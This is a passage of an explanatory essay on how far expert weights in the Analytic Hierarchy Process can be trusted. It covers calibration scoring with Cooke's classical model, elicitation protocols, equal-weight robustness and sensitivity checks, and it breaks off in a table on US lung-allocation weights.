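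Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. His team entered a five-year tournament for forecasting current events and selected a small group of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 people by their measured performance. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) reports that this group beat both unstructured expert judgement and purely statistical methods. This is compatible with his earlier finding, because the tournament asked about events in the nearer future and his team chose the superforecasters by their results.

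Experts' confidence is a poor substitute for such results. Kahneman and Klein note that people often feel confident because their information fits together, even when it is flimsy. Similarly, an expert's judgements can have a good consistency ratio (CR) and still be inaccurate.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Our geologists could face a milder version of this problem. If the council reinforces every slope they call dangerous, those slopes won't fail, and the geologists will never learn which warnings were wrong.

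### Which AHP tasks meet the conditions?

Engineers who inspect the slopes along a mountain road after every storm might see dozens of small landslides a year, and within days they can compare the slopes that failed with those that held. This is a fairly regular environment with quick feedback. If the engineers use AHP to weigh steepness, rainfall and rock type as causes of these landslides, their weights deserve some trust, at least for small landslides on that road.

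The 2001 AHP forecast of the American economic recovery, described in the previous section, doesn't meet the conditions. An economist sees only a handful of recessions in a career, and each may have different causes. Feedback is also slow: the official announcement that the recession had ended came only in 2003. An economist's long experience is therefore weak evidence that the next forecast will be accurate.

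Many panels are only partly reliable, because professionals can be skilled at one part of their job and not at another. Auditors, for instance, may be good at judging hard figures such as unpaid customer bills but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. *Assessing Financial Statement Risks among MCDM Techniques* (2025) applies AHP to the risks in company accounts and accepts the experts' estimates if their inconsistency is no more than 10%. An auditor could pass that check on both kinds of risk while knowing much more about one of them.

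Even the road engineers face a difficulty that Kahneman and Klein's account doesn't address. They find out whether a particular slope failed, but never whether steepness deserved a weight of 0.637. People can also recognise a dangerous case without being able to explain how. The neonatal nurses couldn't at first describe the signs they relied on, and researchers had to identify them by asking about specific incidents. Some of the signs were the opposite of those in adults. If someone had asked the nurses to compare the importance of signs in pairs, they might have left out the ones that mattered most.

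It may therefore be better to ask such experts about cases and infer the weights. Lewis Goldberg tried this in 1970 with 29 clinicians, who used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He had the test profiles of 861 patients whose diagnoses were known. He estimated from each clinician's judgements how much weight that person gave to each of the test's 11 scales. A formula using those weights was almost always more accurate on new patients than the clinician it was based on. The clinicians judged similar patients differently from one day to the next, while the formula treated them alike. Road engineers could similarly rate the danger of 50 slopes, and the analyst could compare the weights inferred from those ratings with the engineers' AHP weights.

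### How the classical model scores experts

The classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, tests experts directly. The analyst asks them the questions that matter for the decision, as well as calibration questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the analyst does or will later.

For each question, the expert gives three numbers that the true value should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below (the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles). A geologist asked how many landslides a valley had last year might answer 20, 40 and 60. These numbers create four intervals. Over many questions, 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

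The first score, statistical accuracy, measures how well the expert's results fit those percentages. The analyst calculates

T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p),

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true values that fell in an interval, p is the share that should have, and the sum runs over the four intervals (an empty interval adds nothing). T is 0 for a perfect fit. The score is the probability that an expert whose percentages were exactly right would get a T at least this large by bad luck, which the analyst reads from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

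The second score, information, rewards narrow intervals. For each question, the analyst takes a range that covers every expert's numbers and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. The score for one question is

Σ p ln(p/r),

where r is the share of that range taken up by each interval. If the range runs from 0 to 100, answers of 20, 40 and 60 score 0.56. Answers of 30, 40 and 50 are twice as precise and score 1.15. An expert's information score is the average over all the questions.

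The expert's weight is their share of influence in the panel, not the weight of a criterion, and it is proportional to the product of the two scores. Suppose three geologists answer ten calibration questions and have average information scores of 0.56, 0.80 and 1.15.

| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
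| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | | |
| First geologist | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Second geologist | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Third geologist | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 |

The third geologist gives the most precise answers, but only four of the ten true values fall within ranges that should have contained nine. Dividing each product by the total gives the geologists weights of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.003. Accuracy affects the weights more than information does because it can vary by several orders of magnitude within a panel, while information usually varies by a factor of less than three, so precise answers can't make up for very poor accuracy.

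The analyst also sets a cut-off for statistical accuracy and gives no weight to anyone below it. A cut-off of 0.05 would exclude the third geologist. Analysts usually choose the cut-off that maximises the combined panel's score. Cooke (2022) explains in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that this typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

Finally, the analyst averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights. Averaging their percentiles instead can produce a range that every expert considers very unlikely. For example, if one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6.

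Ten questions are enough to reveal the third geologist's poor accuracy but not to distinguish reliably between the other two. If one of the true values above the second geologist's 95th percentile had fallen slightly below it, that geologist's accuracy would have been 0.71 instead of 0.31. The weights of the first two geologists would then have switched, to 0.40 and 0.60. Cooke acknowledges that ten questions allow only coarse distinctions, but defends the number as a compromise that doesn't overburden the experts.

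### How experts have scored

Studies using the classical model suggest that most experts are too sure of themselves. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate in 33 studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the data to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of these experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05.

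These professionals were answering questions from their own fields, so a job title is not enough to make someone's estimates reliable. But they also had to say how uncertain they were, which is harder than knowing the subject. Someone can know a great deal about landslides and still give ranges that are too narrow.

The figures may also make experts look somewhat worse than they are. The test assumes that the questions are independent, but analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years, so one surprise can make many answers wrong. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, recalculated the scores of 453 experts in 45 studies. With the usual method, 75% of the experts scored below 0.05. If dependence halved the information in the questions, 53% would score that low. In three studies with many related questions,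 Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 questions were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones. The correction improved some experts' results but didn't change the overall verdict on any of the three panels.

The differences between experts seem mostly real. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling each panel's answers among its members, 1,000 times per study. If the differences were due to luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have been above the 95th percentile of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but this happened in 20. They estimate that luck might explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

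### Does weighting experts by performance help?

Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in the 33 studies. Performance weighting had the higher combined score in all but one study when tested in-sample, meaning on the same questions used to set the weights. This test is easy to pass because the weights had already been fitted to those answers.

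They then set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. Cooke and colleagues found that it did better in 42 of the larger set of 49 studies.

Performance weighting has the advantage because it produces narrower ranges, even though it was less statistically accurate in the test. Its average accuracy score on the held-out questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. A decision-maker who mainly wants to avoid surprises might reasonably prefer equal weights.

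The weights can also be unstable. One study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 questions. When Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights separately for each possible selection of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1. The tests therefore support the general method more than any particular set of weights.

A simple average can do well even when individual experts do badly, as in a panel on political violence with 16 experts and 21 questions. According to Calleo, all 15 experts who answered every question had an accuracy below 0.001. In Cooke's 2022 figures, the equally weighted average had an accuracy of 0.44, compared with 0.13 for the performance-weighted average. The experts' ranges were probably too narrow but in different places, so averaging them produced a wider and more realistic range. Averaging doesn't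 always work. In another of Cooke's 58 studies, both kinds of average had an accuracy below 0.0001.

### Clemen's criticism and the replies

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the method's scoring gives experts a reason to report their honest beliefs on every question, and whether the method still does well on questions that weren't used to set the experts' weights.

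Cooke replied that a rule which rewards honest answers to each question can still favour the wrong expert. In his example in *Response to discussants* (2008), two forecasters each give a probability of rain for 1,000 days, using 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% for 100 days each. The first forecaster's probabilities exactly match how often it rains: on 5 of the days given 5%, 15 of those given 15%, and so on. For the second, it never rains on days given less than 50% and always rains on the others. Under a standard rule of the kind Clemen had in mind, the first forecaster scores 0.665 and the second 0.835. Cooke regards this as a failure of the rule, because the second forecaster's probabilities are far from how often it actually rained.

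Whether it is a failure depends on what the forecasts are for. Someone deciding only whether to carry an umbrella would do better with the second forecaster, who always gives a probability above 50% when it rains and below 50% when it doesn't. This matters for AHP, which often needs only a ranking. On the AUC, the ranking measure used earlier for hazard maps, the first forecaster gets 0.83 and the second a perfect 1. The classical model's scores could favour a geologist whose ranking is worse, so an analyst who wants to rank hillsides by danger should not simply copy them.

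To test performance weighting on new questions, Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke responded by splitting the questions in 13 studies into halves and using each half to set weights for the other. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

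Cooke also argued that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weighting, and Colson and Cooke explain why with a coin example. One expert says that the chance of heads is 0.8 and another says 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both get equal weight, so the combined forecast is 0.5. But if the analyst removes one tail, the first expert appears to have done better and gets four times the weight of the second. The combined chance of tails falls to 0.32, and the forecast is then tested on the missing tail. Removing a head likewise lowers the combined chance of heads to 0.32.

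The example exaggerates a real effect. With six heads and four tails, one expert is already well ahead, and removing a toss changes the forecasts much less. Some of the loss is also real and comes from setting weights from so few answers.

Later tests by other researchers gave mixed results. Lin and Cheng also removed one question at a time and found a significant advantage for performance weighting in 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40. Eggstaff and colleagues tried nearly every possible way of splitting the questions in 62 studies and found that performance weighting did significantly better.

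*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises the further objection that early comparisons judged the classical model by the same score it uses to set the weights. Splitting the questions doesn't solve this problem. Using a different measure helps more, and the classical model also did well that way. In Eggstaff's test, its central estimate was closer to the truth than that of equal weighting in 74% of predictions.

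Calleo's simulations suggest that the usual cut-off may lose much of the benefit of weighting experts by performance. With eight experts and 20 questions, weighting everyone by performance reduced the error on new questions by about 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. When the cut-off left only one or two experts, the reduction was at most 6% and sometimes zero. These experts were simulated, but the result fits the instability in the ice-sheet study.

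More calibration questions also help. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of language models answering test questions in several subjects. With five calibration questions per subject, the panel got 85.9% right, slightly less than the 86.5% with a single set of weights for all subjects. With 50 questions per subject, Cooke's weights did better than the single set, by 87.4% to 86.8%. People rarely have the patience for 50 questions, so a human panel may benefit less from weighting each subject separately.

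The evidence favours performance weighting over a plain average when the analyst has enough good calibration questions, but the advantage is modest. The stronger reason to use these questions is that they can help the analyst identify a panel, or a confident panel member, whose estimates are unreliable.

### Protocols for asking a group

Other methods focus more on how the experts answer. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, each expert first makes a private judgement. A facilitator then shows everyone's answers and leads a discussion. Finally, the group agrees on one distribution, which should represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

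The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) also starts with private answers. The experts see each other's answers without names, discuss the reasons for the differences and then answer again in private. The analyst averages the second answers, so the experts don't have to agree.

Both protocols try to limit anchoring by asking for the lowest and highest plausible values before a best estimate. An expert who starts with a best estimate of 40 may stay close to it and give too narrow a range. This order can't remove anchoring entirely, because the limits could become anchors themselves. Having experts first answer in private also keeps them from anchoring each other.

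In IDEA, experts can keep their own view without having to defend it in front of a senior colleague. SHELF depends more on the facilitator to manage group pressure, because a forceful member can still dominate the search for agreement. But SHELF's discussion may do more to resolve misunderstandings. Neither method can correct an error that all the experts share.

Kahneman and Klein recommend a quicker exercise called a premortem. The group imagines that its plan has ended in disaster, and each member spends two minutes writing down why. Everyone then reads out their reasons, starting with the leader. This makes it easier for people to voice doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves. Before an AHP session, a premortem could also uncover a criterion that nobody had listed.

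An analyst could use most of the IDEA protocol in AHP without changing AHP's calculations. For each pair, the experts would give the lowest and highest ratios they consider plausible, then their best answer. They would discuss any large differences before answering again in private. The analyst would take the geometric mean of the second answers and could use the ranges to check whether the top-ranked option changes.

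Asking for ranges may also improve a panel's single best estimate. When Cooke and colleagues compared ways of getting one, averaging the experts' own best estimates did worst, with typical errors 1.46 times as large as those from averaging their full distributions and taking the median. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their best estimates was 533, while the median of the combined distribution was close to 200. The gain would probably be smaller in AHP, where the scale stops at 9 and the geometric mean already reduces the influence of very high answers.

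### Can AHP experts be tested in this way?

Predictive weights can be paired with calibration questions, but no AHP study appears to have used such questions to score its experts before using their weights. Among the closest studies, Wedley used questions with known answers to study the comparisons rather than to decide how far to trust each person. Monti and Carenini, in *Dealing with the Expert Inconsistency in Probability Elicitation*, adapted AHP to get probabilities from experts for a belief network, a model that links uncertain events. Probabilities can be checked against how often events happen, but they stress AHP's ability to measure the expert's inconsistency.

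The missing tests are not especially hard to design. Before asking geologists about a valley with no landslide records, an analyst could test them on a similar valley that has records by asking, "How many times more often did slopes steeper than 35 degrees fail than slopes between 25 and 35 degrees?" The geologists would give a low, middle and high ratio, as in the classical model. Questions about events that haven't happened yet are even better, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020). If the decision can wait, the analyst could ask about the coming rainy season and score the answers afterwards.

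Such questions would show whether the geologists know about landslides and how uncertain they are, but not whether they can turn that knowledge into good weights. To check that, the analyst can rank the slopes in the valley with records using each geologist's weights, then calculate the AUC of each ranking. If some geologists' weights do better than equal weights, the analyst can give those geologists more influence and ideally check the new combination in a third valley.

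The analyst could also show each geologist 20 pairs of slopes, one that failed and one that didn't, and ask which was which. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. But a geologist who gets 75% right in the long run could easily score anywhere from 13 to 17 on a single test, so it would be a mistake to rank good geologists by small differences in score. If a geologist did well on this test but their weights ranked the slopes badly, they could probably recognise danger but not explain it, like the neonatal nurses. In that case, the analyst should infer the weights from the geologist's judgements of slopes.

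Whichever test the analyst chooses, the questions must resemble the real task. A geologist who knows the small landslides along a road may know little about the rare collapse of a whole mountainside, so good scores on questions about small landslides could create false confidence in the geologist's judgement of large ones.

Preference weights can't be tested in this way, because there is no correct weight for patients in a hospital's decision. Kahneman and Klein's conditions don't apply either. A doctor may have learnt from years of feedback how long patients are likely to live, but that doesn't make them an authority on how much patients' comfort should count against the hospital's finances. Calibration questions can still test the factual beliefs behind a preference. If a board member gives costs a high weight because they believe home care is very expensive, the analyst can check what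 it costs.

When judging the preferences themselves, the analyst has to ask whether the right people took part and whether they stand by the result. It helps to show them what the weights imply. The hospice group's weights of 0.637 for benefits to the patient and 0.258 for benefits to the institution imply that it would accept a loss of 0.2 in the institution's score to gain 0.1 in the patients' score, but not a loss of 0.3. If the members disagree with either part, they should revise the weights. If they accept both but the patients' families don't, no test of expertise can settle the disagreement, so the hospital has to decide whose preferences should count.

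## How much does an error in the weights change the decision?

Even good experts get the weights somewhat wrong, so an analyst needs to know whether an error of a plausible size would change the choice. That depends mainly on how close the options are and how strongly the criteria conflict.

Suppose the hospice group compares two new options, again called X and Y. The members rate each option separately, so the scores on a criterion don't have to sum to 1.

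| | A (weight 0.637) | B (weight 0.258) | C (weight 0.105) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.524 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.538 |

Y wins narrowly. But if the group had answered 2 instead of 3 for A against B, the weights would have been 0.582, 0.309 and 0.109, and X would have won by 0.546 to 0.527. The consistency ratio (CR) does not detect this sensitivity, and would have improved from 0.033 to about 0.003 with the changed answer.

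Still, the mistake would make little difference, because the two options have nearly equal totals. If the second set of weights is right and the group chooses Y, the chosen option scores 0.527 instead of 0.546, about 3% less.

### Why equal weights often predict well

In the 1970s, psychologists found that a formula can predict well even if its weights are far from the best ones. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared several ways of combining the same information. The table shows how strongly each set of predictions correlated with the outcome.

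| Outcome | Judges | Weights inferred from the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Dawes and a colleague fixed the direction of each factor in advance and randomized only the size of its weight. These random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights in the first two studies and better in the third. Equal weights beat the judges' weights every time. Hogarth (2006), in *On ignoring scientific evidence*, recalls that one journal rejected these findings as "premature" and that experts at a conference called them "impossible".

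This is because totals based on different weights tend to be similar. Suppose two uncorrelated measures have the same variance, and we give one a weight of 1/3 and the other 2/3. If we swap the weights, the new totals still have a correlation of 0.80 with the old ones. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* calls this the "flat maximum" effect. Near the best weights, large changes in the weights make little difference to the predictions.

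The effect is stronger when the criteria rise and fall together. In 1975, Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth worked out the lowest possible correlation between totals with equal weights and totals with any other positive weights. If there are k criteria, all varying equally, and each pair has a correlation of r, it is

√((1 + (k − 1)r) / k).

With three criteria, this gives a correlation of at least 0.82 if r is 0.5, and at least 0.58 if the criteria are unrelated. If r is −0.4, the correlation can fall as low as 0.26.

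Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, calculated the average loss from using equal weights when the true regression weights could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. With three unrelated predictors, equal weights explain about 6 percentage points less of the variation in the outcome. (The paper's formula gives half that, because the proof omits a factor of 2.) The loss is modest, but the calculation assumes that no true weight is more than three times another, whereas the hospice group gave A six times the weight of C.

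Equal weights also have an advantage when data are scarce, because regression then fits its weights partly to noise. Dawes suggests that regression needs at least 15 to 20 cases per predictor to do better. The table roughly fits this rule. Regression did clearly better in the first study, which had 861 patients and 11 predictors, but not in the second, which had 90 students and 10 predictors.

Newman (1977), in *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies*, was more sceptical. In his simulations, equal weights beat regression only when there were fewer than about 50 cases and the true weights were all positive and fairly similar. He still recommended always including equal weights as a baseline. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026) adds that this research doesn't show that such simple formulas generally do better in new environments.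 Geologists who reuse weights from one valley in another therefore can't assume that equal weights would be safer.

All this assumes that someone has scored each criterion in the right direction. If our geologists gave gentle slopes a high danger score by mistake, equal weights would make the map worse. Experts seem to contribute most by choosing the factors and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome. The studies did not test AHP weights, so they don't prove that equal weights would beat them, but they strengthen the case for using equal weights as a benchmark for experts' predictive weights.

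### Why choices among good options are different

A prediction formula has to cover every case, good and bad, but a group making a choice only has to find the best option. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argues that this difference undermines the case for equal weights.

The group can ignore any option that another one beats on every criterion. Among the rest, an option that is better than another on one criterion must be worse on at least one other. For example, test scores and grades may be correlated across all applicants to a graduate school, but the school doesn't need a formula to choose between an applicant who is strong on both and one who is weak on both. The choice is difficult when one applicant has high test scores and low grades and the other has low test scores and high grades.

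The weights matter much more when the criteria are negatively correlated. Suppose the true weights of two criteria are 0.75 and 0.25. If the criteria are uncorrelated, totals calculated with equal weights have a correlation of 0.89 with the true totals, so they account for about 79% of the variation in the true totals. McClelland calculates that equal weights account for only about 12% if the criteria have a correlation of −0.93, which he considers typical of a moderate conflict.

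But the group may lose much less than these figures suggest. In the same example, the best available option scores 0.95 on the first criterion and 0.32 on the second, for a total of 0.79. Equal weights would pick an option that scores 0.71 on both, for a total of 0.71, or 90% of the best. Reversing the weights would pick an option with a total of only 0.47.

Ranking the criteria in the right order therefore prevents most of the loss. If the true weight of the less important criterion is 0.25, any estimate from 0.1 to 0.4 gives at least 95% of the best total. When the conflict is severe, though, equal weights can be a poor choice even if the true weights are only slightly unequal.

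A motoring club rated 24 cars on 11 criteria. Using the club's own weights, the best car scored 68 points, while the car ranked first under equal weights scored 59, a loss of 13%. Weights based only on the order of importance (11 for the most important criterion, 10 for the next and so on) led to the same choice as the club's weights. For the hospice group, such weights would be 0.500, 0.333 and 0.167. X would then rank first instead of Y, which ranks first under the group's stated weights, but the difference in value is under 3%.

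### Different techniques, similar totals

van Til, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues (2014), in *Does technique matter*, tested how far the choice of weighting technique affects a result. Sixty Dutch and Canadian students weighted 14 criteria for deciding which health treatments to fund, such as the severity of the disease and the effect on the budget. Each student used a five-point rating scale and one of four other approaches, with 15 students in each group. (One group both ranked the criteria and allocated points.)

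The first two columns of figures compare each technique's weights with those from the rating scale. The last two show a treatment's value as a percentage of the maximum, using performance scores from an earlier study.

| Second technique | Correlation within one student's answers | Correlation between group averages | Average value | Range across students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 0.43 | 0.71 | 45.4% | 42% to 49% |
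| Allocating points | 0.50 | 0.83 | 45.5% | 42% to 51% |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.45 | 0.78 | 46.6% | 38% to 59% |
| Choosing best and worst from sets of four | 0.66 | 0.97 | 45.4% | 43% to 47% |
| Rating within a hierarchy | 0.53 | 0.83 | 45.2% | 42% to 47% |

Individual students often gave rather different weights from one technique to another, but the average value of the treatment hardly changed. Van Til and colleagues conclude that the choice of technique has a negligible effect on group decisions but matters for individual ones.

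The conclusion about groups goes further than the experiment supports, because the experiment did not rank any options. We can infer little from an average value near 46% about whether a rival treatment would have ranked higher, especially if the two were close. With 14 criteria, the average weight is only 0.07, so moving some weight from one criterion to another can't change the total score much unless the scores on those two criteria differ widely.

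The spread among individuals is also hard to interpret. Pairwise comparison produced the widest range of values partly because it separated the criteria most strongly. Some of that range may be error, but some may reflect real disagreement about what health services should pay for.

### Finding the switching points

The simplest check is to change one weight until another option wins. In the hospice example, the analyst can lower A's weight and split the amount removed between B and C in proportion to their current weights. Y's lead disappears when A's weight falls from 0.637 to about 0.61.

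Few people could say whether their true weight for A is 0.61 or 0.64. The original answers are easier to discuss, so the analyst can find the switching point for each answer while holding the other two fixed.

| Comparison | Group's answer | X wins if the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | below about 2.5 |
| A against C | 5 | below about 3.7 |
| B against C | 3 | above about 4.5 |

The group should focus its discussion on whether benefits to the patient matter at least 2.5 times as much as benefits to the institution, because a small change in this ratio is enough to change the result.

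Sometimes this check shows that most options don't need further discussion. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted new handgun ammunition, and opponents objected that the proposed bullets would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman had ballistics experts rate 80 bullets on how well they stopped a person from shooting back and how severely they injured people. McClelland found that 77 of the 80 could not rank first under any weights.

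| Weight on stopping effectiveness | Winning bullet's score for stopping effectiveness | Winning bullet's score for avoiding injury |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.33 to 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Above 0.54 | 1 | 0 |

The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The city adopted a bullet that was more effective and less harmful than its old one, and Dawes presents the case as a success for equal weights. McClelland is less satisfied, because if stopping effectiveness should have had a weight of 0.7, the bullet chosen by equal weights was worth only 65% of the best one.

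These views are compatible. A bullet that is better on both criteria is an improvement whatever the weights, but whether it is the best one available depends on a value judgement. Equal weights gave the policymakers a compromise on that judgement, and a weight of 0.55 would have led them to choose a very different bullet.

The check may be quick when the gap between options is large. In *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, Ahuja (2026) rated four language models on seven aspects of their work on banking documents and weighted the aspects equally. The lowest model averaged 3.15 out of 5 and the other three at least 4.09, so Ahuja argues that no plausible weights would change which model came last. That is reasonable for a gap this large, and certain if the lowest model scored below the others on every aspect. But the top two models averaged 4.31 and 4.30, so a small change in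 the weights could easily reverse their order.

### Drawing the weights at random

Changing one answer at a time can make a result look safer than it is, because several answers may be slightly wrong at once. A simulation can vary all the answers together. It multiplies each one by a random error, recalculates the weights, records the winning option and repeats this thousands of times.

The table gives approximate results for the hospice example with the scores of X and Y held fixed. The errors are independent, and about two-thirds of the random answers fall within the stated factor of the group's own answer.

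| Typical error in each answer | What this means for an answer of 3 | Share of draws in which Y wins |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 1.1 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 93% |
| A factor of 1.25 | 2.4 to 3.75 | 74% |
| A factor of 1.5 | 2 to 4.5 | 63% |
| A factor of 2 | 1.5 to 6 | 57% |

The result depends heavily on the size of the errors, which the analyst has to choose. The analyst can base this choice on the ranges that experts give for each pair, or on how much their answers change when they repeat the questionnaire. With a small panel, the draws should also allow for the chance that other experts would have answered differently.

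Greco, Siraj and Lundy, in *Preference Analysis Using Random Spanning Trees*, instead estimate the uncertainty from the contradictions between the expert's own answers. Any two of the hospice group's three answers are enough to calculate a full set of weights, so there are three possible sets. These are the same sets we got earlier by repairing one answer at a time.

| Answers used | Weights of A, B and C | Winner |
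|---|---|---|
| A against B, B against C | 0.692, 0.231, 0.077 | Y |
| A against B, A against C | 0.652, 0.217, 0.130 | Y |
| B against C, A against C | 0.556, 0.333, 0.111 | X |

Y therefore wins in two cases out of three. In larger problems the method also varies the comparisons between the options, and there are soon too many combinations to list, so Greco and colleagues draw them at random. They calculate that about 16,600 draws will estimate each share to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. This precision applies only to the simulation, because more draws won't improve the experts' answers.

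They applied the method to Saaty's example of parents choosing between three schools. The usual calculation gives school B a score of 0.38, A 0.37 and C 0.25. Across all 944,784 combinations, A scores higher than B in 51%, and C comes first in fewer than 0.1%. The parents can safely rule out C, but their answers don't settle the choice between A and B.

This method wrongly treats consistent answers as certain. If the hospice group changes its answer for A against B by one step on the scale, from 3 to 2, the result goes from Y winning two of the three cases to X winning all three, although the group may be just as unsure as before. The method is better at detecting doubt about the decision than at ruling it out, so an analyst who uses it should also test random errors of a plausible size.

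Neither kind of share is the probability that an option is the right choice. For preference weights, a share near 50% may mean that members care about both options almost equally, or that half strongly want one option and half strongly want the other. The analyst can tell these apart by calculating each member's result separately. For predictive weights, a close result is a reason to look for more data on the comparison that decides it.

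### What these checks miss

Random draws are centred on the experts' answers, so they can't reveal an error that all the experts share. Suppose A should be only 1.5 times as important as B, but everyone on the panel has been trained to see it as 3 times as important. With the other two answers unchanged, X would score 0.561 and Y 0.519 under the correct weights. But if the analyst assumes typical errors of a factor of 1.1, Y scores higher in 93% of the draws. Adding similar experts to the panel could lead the analyst to assume even smaller errors and become more confident in the wrong option.

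The same checks also hold the scores fixed unless the analyst varies them too. In the original example, raising X's score on A from 0.40 to 0.43 would make X win. For a landslide map, uncertainty about how much rain falls on each slope could matter more than uncertainty about the weight given to rainfall.

A missing criterion is harder to deal with, because there is no weight to vary. The hospice group left out risk because it assumed risk was the same for every option. If X scored 0.6 on risk and Y scored 0.5, X would win if the weight of risk exceeded about 0.12. The group could not have discovered this by changing the weights of A, B and C.

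Dawes describes a case where choosing the right factor mattered more than combining several. Forty-three bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified about 44 correctly, while the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 48.

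## Can expert weights run an automated system, and can a language model supply them?

Expert weights can work in an automated system if someone keeps checking their effects. The software applies the same weights to thousands of cases, and usually nobody looks at each result. Some researchers also want language models to replace the experts. The models can produce consistent weights cheaply, but there is little evidence so far that the weights are right.

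### What changes when software applies the weights

Suppose the council's software scores 5,000 slopes every night using the geologists' weights of 0.637 for steepness, 0.258 for rainfall and 0.105 for rock type. A barrier closes the road below any slope that scores above 0.6.

An automated system repeats any error in its weights on every slope it assesses. A geologist who judges slopes one at a time will overrate steepness on some days and underrate it on others, and these errors partly cancel out. If the weight for steepness is too high, the software will keep closing roads below steep, dry slopes and leaving them open below gentler, wet ones.

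The software also can't account for a case the geologists didn't anticipate. Suppose a wildfire burns the vegetation off a slope that scores 0.4 on steepness, 0.5 on rainfall and 0.3 on rock type. Its total is still 0.42, so the road stays open. A geologist who visited the slope would see the burnt ground and worry, but the model has no criterion for it.

Weights can also become wrong because the data drift. Suppose the software scores rainfall from 0 for a dry day to 1 for 100 mm, the highest daily figure on record when the geologists set the weights. On a 100 mm day, a slope that scores 0.6 on steepness and 0.5 on rock type gets a total of 0.69, and the road closes. Then a storm brings 200 mm. If the software rescales the data so that 200 mm scores 1, a 100 mm day scores only 0.5, and the same slope in the same rain gets a total of 0.56. The road then stays open, even though the weights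 haven't changed. If the software instead caps the score at 1, it treats 200 mm as no worse than 100 mm. The analyst therefore has to fix both ends of each scale and have the software flag any data beyond them.

### Weights in American lung allocation

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) manages organ allocation in the United States. Since March 2023, it has ranked the patients who could receive each donor's lungs by a score out of 100, using weights that draw on an AHP survey. Hospitals can decline an offer, but the score largely determines which patient is offered the lungs first.

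The survey had 196 respondents, of whom 44% were professionals at transplant hospitals and 31% belonged to a group of patients and relatives (Alcorn, 2020, *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*). They took eight minutes on average to make 16 comparisons, or about half a minute per comparison. A committee then adjusted the weights with the help of simulations (Miller and Alcorn, 2021, *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*).

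For comparison, *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) inferred the weights implicit in the old rules from records of how those rules had ranked patients. Six groups of respondents count equally in the survey figures below.

| Factor | Old rules (inferred) | Survey | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival without a transplant) | 7% | 18% | 25% |
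| Expected survival after a transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% |
| Being under 18 | 4% | 22% | 20% |
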